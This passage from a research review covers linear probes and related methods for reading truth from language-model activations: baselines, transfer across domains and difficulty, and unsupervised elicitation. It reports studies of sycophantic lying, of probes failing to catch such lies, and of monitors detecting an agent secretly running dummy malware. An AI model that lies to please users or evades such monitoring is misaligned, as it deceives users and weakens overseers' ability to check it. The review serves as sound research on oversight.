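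In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the size of the error fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and at least 43.8% in every model. Predicting the next token isn't the same as knowing a fact, but the result is a reason not to treat a raw probe score as evidence of hidden information.

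A clear signal remained in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but almost none remained in those with 3 and 8 billion. A failure to find hidden information in one model may therefore not apply to other models in the same family.

For factual errors, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong predictor from visible information. It used the chosen answer, its format and text, the probabilities of its words, its consistency across repeated attempts, and the prompt. They then added a probe's score *H* to this combined predictor *S*\* and measured the gain:

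$$\Delta_H=\text{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

One task asked for the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Visible information | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
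| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

The probe was most accurate on catalogue numbers, but it also added the least there. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number missing from the catalogue. For Qwen, the number alone predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data. A probe can add very little on a task where the answer's text predicts its label this well.

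The gain also depends on how much of the visible information the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and including the full explanation cut its gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen mostly wrote a single letter, so its gain barely changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277. With these fuller baselines, the gains on both tasks are 14% to 17% of the distance to a perfect score. Since this share is similar across tasks, the gains on catalogue numbers are very small mainly because the baseline left little room for improvement.

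*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with baselines based on features of the question, such as its wording, subject, year and expected difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 47% of questions about events before its training data ended and on 20% of later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore included obscure questions about earlier events, many of which the model got wrong. The probe predicted whether the model's answers were correct with accuracy 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline on the whole set and 3.0 points above it on the earlier events. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points below the best baseline.

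The same model's activations were more useful for telling refusals from wrong answers, beating the baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei argues that the activations must encode refusal because it is something the model does, but they need not encode correctness because that depends on the world.

Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, because its probe for correct answers beat the baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions. On one of those sets, the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. A gain of about three points is therefore typical of some models and datasets, but it isn't a limit on what activations contain.

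These gains are not directly comparable with the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, which concerns ranking the answers to a single question.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

As in the experiments with sums and robot programs, a flexible probe may do part of the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. A control task keeps the inputs but gives them arbitrary labels. For example, a researcher could assign each city at random to group A or group B, then train a probe to predict the group from activations on sentences about the city. The model cannot have learned these groups in training, so if the probe predicts them correctly in new sentences about the same cities, it must have memorised which city belongs to which group. A score of 95% on the real labels is weak evidence of knowledge in the model if the same probe reaches 90% on arbitrary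 labels, and much better evidence if it reaches only 55%.

Shuffling the labels separately for every item is a different check. When Carmichael did this, the probe's signal disappeared. This should happen unless there is an error such as test data leaking into the training data. But a random shuffle leaves the probe nothing consistent to memorise, so it doesn't measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

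When labels are calculated by a rule, researchers can change that rule instead, as Jin and Rinard did with the robot's commands. They can also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model. Probes can score high even on networks with random weights, because the activations still carry information about the input.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some researchers replace the probe with a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. This *describing model* can also draw on what it learned in its own training. When asked what the activations reveal about Japan's currency, it might read "yen" from them, or read only "Japan" and supply the currency from its training.

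*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods for describing a model's activations in words. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the describing model without further training, while LIT inserts a whole layer's activations into a model trained to answer questions about them. On six sets of facts, such as currencies and the sports that athletes play, LIT averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when it received only the original text. Tests on these facts therefore can't show whether a method reads anything beyond the input.

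The researchers then invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the attributes matched what a person's name might suggest, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes between people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and the describing model's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the names and attributes were both made up, the two methods scored zero on all six attributes.

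Those zeros don't prove that the methods missed readable information. A linear probe in a related test recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes, so the attributes may have been hard to find in the activations.

Reversing the roles gave clearer evidence. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target, so the target's activations couldn't contain them. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Guessing explains some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had several attempts, but it is unlikely to explain LIT's 45% on favourite foods.

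This problem makes domains with calculable answers risky for testing such tools. The researchers reconstructed the input text from a layer's activations, and answering from that text matched LIT on most of the six sets of facts. A describing model that recovers "347 + 286" can do the addition itself, and it can also work out the output of a short program or solve a logic puzzle. A fairer test uses facts that only the target model has learned, such as a secret word or the maker of an invented bus, and repeats the questions with activations from a copy of the model that never learned those facts.

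## Does a truth signal work in another domain or on harder questions?

A researcher who fits a probe to sums or capital cities usually wants to use it on other questions that have no answer key. Researchers disagree about whether this can work. Some think a model has one general truth direction, so a probe that finds it on cities will also work on chemistry or logic. Others think a model has separate signals for separate tasks, so a probe fitted to cities may detect only whether a city and a country belong together.

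### The early case for one direction

The best-known case that a truth signal works across domains is Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which used short true and false statements and three sizes of Llama 2. Part of the evidence was that a signal found in comparisons of numbers also worked on Spanish–English translations, which cues in the wording can't explain.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text instead of truth. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the models represent more than plausibility. They then took a direction from statements about cities and added it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false translations. This closed about 85% of the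 gap between the model's average responses to false and true translations.

The directions for different sets of statements aligned "often, but not always", and the paper does not claim that one direction fits everything. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two sets separated in the same direction.

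In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for why probes often fail on negated sentences. They described the activations **x** for a statement with two directions:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\boldsymbol{\mu}+\tau\,\mathbf{t}_G+\tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

Here **μ** is an average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The general direction **t**_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction **t**_P also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated sentences.

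A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the general direction **t**_G from the polarity direction **t**_P, so it learns their sum. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated sentence is proportional to τ(|**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²). The probe therefore ranks true negated sentences above false ones if **t**_G is longer, and below them if **t**_P is longer.

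### Facts, counting and arithmetic, layer by layer

Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction extends by fitting linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks:

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
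| Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Munich, … |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
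| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could separate true from false single facts almost perfectly as early as layer 4. Probes did this for arithmetic only in much later layers. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation expressions had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

Counting among two cities gave results similar to simple recall, probably because the model can just check both. With three cities, the best AUROC fell from about 1.0 to 0.8, and longer lists had little further effect. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list.

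The early success on single facts was misleading, because in layers 4 to 10 probes trained on single facts ranked the negated facts almost perfectly backwards, with AUROCs near 0. Testing only affirmative sentences would not have revealed this failure. It occurred because the polarity direction was stronger than the general direction in the earlier layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction was stronger by layer 16. Bürger and colleagues based their two-direction picture on layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard it as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions.

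By layer 25, probes worked on some other tasks but not on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Prompt asks for a judgment? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Single, negated and paired facts | no | 0.96 |
| One operation | Single, negated and paired facts | yes | 1.00 |
| Two operations | Single, negated and paired facts | yes | 0.96 |
| Count among two cities | Count among five cities | no | 0.57 |
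| Two operations | Three operations | no | below 0.65 |

The transfer from arithmetic to facts is strong evidence for a shared direction. Many of the false sums have the wrong last digit, but that cue doesn't help with facts such as the location of Paris. Plausibility can't explain the result either, because the average includes negated facts, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

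The two-city probe failed on five-city counts even though the activations contained a signal. A probe trained on those counts reached 0.82, and the two-city probe kept only about a fifth of that advantage over guessing. The failure on three operations is harder to interpret, because under one prompt even a probe trained on three-operation expressions reached only 0.59. The models may have been unable to do these calculations, but Poulis and colleagues didn't test the models' own answers.

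For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it produced truth directions almost at right angles to those found without an instruction. Other wordings gave similar directions. With such instructions, arithmetic probes transferred better to facts in the Llama models, while in the Gemma models mainly the counting probes improved.

A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", shifted the directions less than the question did and didn't improve transfer. But the question had little effect without the final "Answer:", so the model may evaluate the statement only where the prompt calls for an answer. Results from two domains are comparable only if the researcher uses the same prompt for both.

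### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Cities and sums are both matters of fact. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range, with statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
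| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match, they counted the new answer as a lie. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so true ones counted as lies.

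In Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as a probe trained on that set alone.

On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, because the set's labels reverse true and false, and one that perfectly tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1. The observed score of 0.55 fits neither pattern. In the other direction, the probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. It had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed, so part of this failure comes from the choice of label.

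The sycophancy result matters more for hidden knowledge, since a model that abandons its answer to please a user may still represent the original one. The labels are uncertain because a user who claims a doctorate might actually persuade the model. Even so, a probe that works on facts, logic and fiction can be close to useless on the untruths an overseer would want to catch.

Training models to be assistants seems to contribute to this. Before that training, probes fitted to four of the kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the 8-billion-parameter one. After it, they reached 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one.

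### What failed transfer does and doesn't rule out

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe can fail in a new domain even when the model has a general truth direction. For example, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mix of the general direction and the polarity direction, and it fails on negated sentences when the polarity direction is stronger. The model still has the general direction, and a probe trained on both kinds of sentence would find it. Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals had a similar result.

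They therefore propose that models have truth directions of varying generality, some that work in every domain, some in a few and some in only one. To look for these directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and more accurate in the other domains. After removing the general and partly shared directions, they still found others that worked well in one domain and hardly at all elsewhere.

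However, the success of joint training doesn't prove that a general direction exists. Suppose one activation is +1 for true statements about cities, −1 for false ones, and 0 for sums. Another does the same for sums and is 0 for cities. A probe trained on either domain would be useless on the other, but a probe that adds the two activations would classify both perfectly, even though the domains share no truth signal. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility to explain why pushing activations along the general direction reduced a model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing them along domain-specific directions slightly increased it.

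The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence that they share something, because in those tests the probe was not trained on the target domain.

Some researchers have instead compared the angles between probes. Earlier work found that truth directions for different tasks were almost at right angles and took this as a sign of separate signals. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer. They replaced it with a version that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary:

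$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The vectors **w**_A and **w**_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This version accounted for 98% of the variation. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect in its own domain, any probe whose outputs closely match B's will also do well there, which makes the 98% less surprising. A wide angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

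### Shortcuts that make transfer look worse or better

A probe may fail on new questions because it learned a shortcut in its training set. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one source of shortcuts. They had three small models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was right. Correct answers appeared equally often with each word, and so did wrong ones, so an answer's length or style alone could not predict the label.

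The table gives AUROCs on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA, which the researchers did not use for training:

| Model | Test set | Ordinary labels, neural network | Balanced labels, neural network | Balanced labels, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
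| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

When the probe was a neural network, balanced labels gave better transfer in five of the six cases. On TriviaQA itself, probes trained with ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, which suggests that these probes had learned cues specific to that dataset. But the two designs also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

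Balancing also protects against shortcuts less than it seems to when the probe is a neural network. If short answers are usually correct, a network can learn to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, so it still relies on length. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The linear probes can't combine cues in this way, so their scores of 0.56 to 0.70 are safer evidence of a shared signal. That signal is weak, given that all three sets contain factual questions.

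Shortcuts can also make transfer look better than it is. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect AUROCs for probes that detect lies about geography, science and history after training on only one of these subjects. Each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have detected the form of the lying responses. Changing the subject is therefore a weak test of transfer if the response format stays the same.

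*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes tested on medical questions mostly kept working when the style of language changed, but that negation and a change of source text caused failures.

### Reasoning tasks and unanswerable questions

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) made the widest comparison of reasoning tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, but their probes predicted whether an activation helps the model solve a problem, rather than whether a statement is true. They had two models reason in writing on 25 tasks, moved single activations from that reasoning into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer, and labeled each activation by whether the answer was then correct.

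| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks for each model, so the tasks share some of the signal. But the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing when the type of reasoning changed. Arithmetic was the most isolated type. In Llama, probes trained on it scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks.

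This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.96 that Poulis and colleagues found for transfer between arithmetic and facts. They probed finished statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", whereas Mehrafarin and Konstas probed activations from the middle of multi-step solutions. A model may represent the correctness of a statement in much the same way for sums and facts about cities, but have no common representation of being on the way to an answer. For a probe fitted to arithmetic, the form of the target question could then matter as much as its subject.

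Whether a signal transfers can also depend on the reason for a label. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to detect unanswerable questions. The questions were unanswerable for one of three reasons: a math problem omitted a quantity, a passage omitted the relevant fact, or nobody knows the answer. There were two datasets for each reason.

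Probes transferred between the two mathematical datasets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two sets of passages with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But probes trained on one set of questions that nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematical datasets, even though they were nearly perfect on their own set.

Differences in how the questions were worded complicate this apparent evidence for separate signals. The questions that nobody can answer came from different sources than the answerable ones, and a simple text classifier could separate them with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict, transfer to mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The results also depended on the choice of layer. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that transfer is reliable between datasets with the same reason,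 but they leave open whether different reasons have separate signals.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Difficulty raises a separate problem, because a probe may have to work on questions in the same domain that are harder than any a person can label. Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy or hard questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

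$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gained on hard questions by training on hard questions, compared with no training, can also be gained by training on easy ones. This share, the "supervision gap recovered", was usually 70% to 100% on four benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The methods included examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and linear probes trained on 160 questions. With examples in the prompt, eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap on college-level science, and third-grade questions recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may draw on a representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty.

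Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing in which the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. They sorted each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning.

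The researchers disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Human measures of difficulty were often poorly related to how difficult questions were for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of math problems but at −0.08 on another. Questions that people consider hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer from easy questions look better than it is.

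The two studies also use different comparisons, so both results could be correct. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, and 62% after training on either easy or hard questions. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovers 100% of the improvement from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of only two points. Kordi and colleagues' models had already been trained to follow instructions, which may have left little to gain, and a single level of the smallest benchmark contained only about 75 questions.

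Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so their results don't directly show how probes behave. How well a probe works on harder questions seems to depend on what makes them harder. In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes trained on easy questions did fairly well on hard ones, but the hard sums only had larger numbers. The probe that failed on longer lists of cities was tested on questions that also required counting. A test that only makes the numbers larger is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on questions that need additional steps.

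### What would settle the disagreement

The two views lead to different predictions about domains outside the probe's training data. Suppose researchers train one probe on cities, another on cities and sums, and a third on cities, sums and syllogisms, then test all three on short programs. If the model has a general truth direction, each added domain should make it harder for the probe to rely on anything else, so its score on programs should rise. If the signals are separate, the probe should do well on every domain it was trained on but stay near chance on programs. According to Ying and colleagues, a 2024 study by another group found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. That favours a general direction, as long as the test sets differed from the training sets in more than subject.

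Researchers should choose the held-out domains before they see any results, because with enough domains they could find some to support either view. They also need a probe trained within each held-out domain, to confirm that there is a signal, and they must choose the layer without using the held-out labels. Kamiński and colleagues set a rule in advance for concluding that the signals were separate. Four of their six models met it when they chose one layer for all datasets, and all six met it when they chose the layer using only the training dataset.

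The cutoff needs the same treatment as the layer. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on all but one domain and set the cutoff without using the held-out domain. For two models, the probes classified 94% to 99% of the mathematical problems as unanswerable but none of the questions about passages, although about half of each set was unanswerable. Within most of the datasets, the probes still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the failure.

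## Do the findings carry over to open-ended judgments?

The transfer experiments ranged from city names to ethics, but every statement had a label that the researchers trusted. Open-ended judgments, such as how good an essay is, have no such labels because there is no agreed way to check the answer. Researchers who want a model's help with these judgments must either train on easier questions or use *unsupervised elicitation* methods such as CCS, which draw answers from a model without any right answers to train on.

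Sceptics argue that unsupervised methods find whatever is most prominent in a model's activations. For sums, the most prominent feature may well be whether the answer is true, but for a political question it could be somebody's opinion. Other researchers report good results on tasks as vague as judging which of two replies is more helpful.

### Prominent features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "z", and let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose a probe gives *h* for the "Yes" version of the question and 1 − *h* for the "No" version. Its loss on every question is

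$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0+0=0$$

A probe that detects only a letter achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. The probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in practice by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. CCS and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the methods' accuracy fell to 50%. The two other methods now separated the prompts by the added word, and CCS did so perfectly in a substantial share of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

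In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the label-free probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt repeated the word Alice had used, rather than her opinion.

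Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text being sorted. The model had to sort texts by topic after seeing examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answered correctly except when the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though the same probes were accurate on other topics. The two other methods were mostly correct on all topics, so this effect is less general than the one with stated opinions.

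Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, in which case someone could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency conditions to a method wouldn't exclude them. The problem should be worst for open-ended judgments, such as whether a tax is fair, because people disagree about them. When nearly everyone agrees, as they do about 22 + 59, it makes no difference whose belief a probe finds.

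### What standard test sets leave out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In those sets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false items are equally common, and every item has an answer. The researchers built sets that lack each of these advantages:

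| What makes it harder | Material | Design |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent feature other than truth | GSM8K problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution | A professor agrees with one solution, or one has altered punctuation or tense. The researchers choose which at random. |
| A prominent feature other than truth | LIAR: political statements from the website PolitiFact | Each statement has a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. |
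| A prominent feature other than truth | Civil Comments: readers' comments from a news site | Each comment has several labels, such as "toxic" and "sexually explicit". |
| Unbalanced training data | Ctrl-Z: sequences of ten computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe, and the rest are malicious. |
| Unbalanced training data | GSM8K solutions | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are correct. |
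| Questions without an answer | GSM8K solutions mixed with liberal and conservative claims | A good method is confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. |

They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. Some methods changed only the prompt, by asking the question directly, adding worked examples with random labels, or *bootstrapping*, in which the model's answers from one round become the labels of the worked examples in the next. The others were probes, including CCS and *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the two halves of the contrast pairs differ most.

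For easy-to-hard generalization, the researchers trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's labeled "larger than" comparisons. This was an unfortunate choice, given how well Garg's text classifiers did on them. The researchers also tried adding other easy statements, but early tests on mathematics gave similar results. As in Burns and colleagues' study, they used the answer key to decide which end of each unsupervised direction meant "true".

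#### A professor, a party and a toxic comment

Including a professor's favoured answer in the prompt lowered most methods' accuracy on the mathematics problems by more than 10 percentage points. Altering punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and altering tense by less than 2. The cue about what someone believes had the largest effect, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' argument.

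The researchers varied what the prompt asked about the political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except groups of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. The results for the comments were similar. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the answers of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

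Canavan and colleagues attribute this to prominence, but the political labels also differ in difficulty. A reader can often tell a statement's leaning from its wording, but judging its accuracy may require facts about a budget or a voting record that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned.

#### Malicious commands

The command sequences came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o mini either did a system administrator's task honestly or tried to download and run dummy malware. Malicious behaviour is rare in real use, so an overseer may have only safe examples to train on. When 99% or 100% of the training data were safe, no method that used those data had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

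A probe trained on number comparisons worked surprisingly well on malware, and the dataset has a possible shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A detector that only recognized the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.79. The easy-to-hard probe had no labels from which to learn this cue, but a probe trained on labelled command sequences could have used it.

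Unbalanced data did less harm on mathematics than the researchers expected. When every training solution was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data. In that case, every version ending in "True" makes a false claim and every version ending in "False" makes a true one, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, although the same reasoning applies to both cases.

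#### Questions about values

A *normative* claim says what ought to be the case, for example that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. Canavan and colleagues wanted methods to give such claims middling scores. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics:

$$\text{Relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

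*G* is the set of scores on mathematics, *P* is the set on political claims, and μ is the average of each. Suppose a method gives correct solutions +1 and wrong ones −1. Its relative confidence is 100% if it gives every political claim 0, 50% if it gives half of them +1 and half −1, and 18% if it gives them all 3. The last figure is low because the method has separated the two subjects instead of judging the claims.

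Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes both kinds of failure. Some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, which is easier here than it would be in practice because the two kinds of text look different. Others treated the political claims as ordinary factual ones. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal answers as correct. An overseer who saw only those confident scores could not tell that the question had no correct answer.

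#### Two partial remedies

The researchers tested two ideas for improving the methods. One combined supervision on easy questions with unsupervised training on hard ones, by adding the loss on labelled comparisons to the CCS loss. The unsupervised part should find features that matter in the new domain, and the easy labels should rule out those unrelated to truth.

The other idea was to use many probes at once, in the hope that at least one tracked the truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 random directions or principal components as probes and added up their scores, weighting each probe either by whether it agreed with the others or by its AUROC on the easy comparisons. Weighting by AUROC combines the two ideas.

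Groups of PCA probes were the only methods that followed accuracy more closely than they followed political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They did not do the equivalent on the readers' comments, and no method did well on all three challenges. Cluster-norm, an earlier proposal that normalizes clusters of activations separately to suppress distracting features, hardly helped with the professor's opinion.

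Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results don't directly cover the strongest published case for unsupervised elicitation.

### Labels that predict one another

That case comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. It looks for a set of true and false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set *D* of questions *x* with labels *y*, the score is

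$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)-I(D)$$

where *I* counts the contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The method builds the set as follows:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, giving priority to any with a logical connection to those already labelled, such as a second answer to the same problem.
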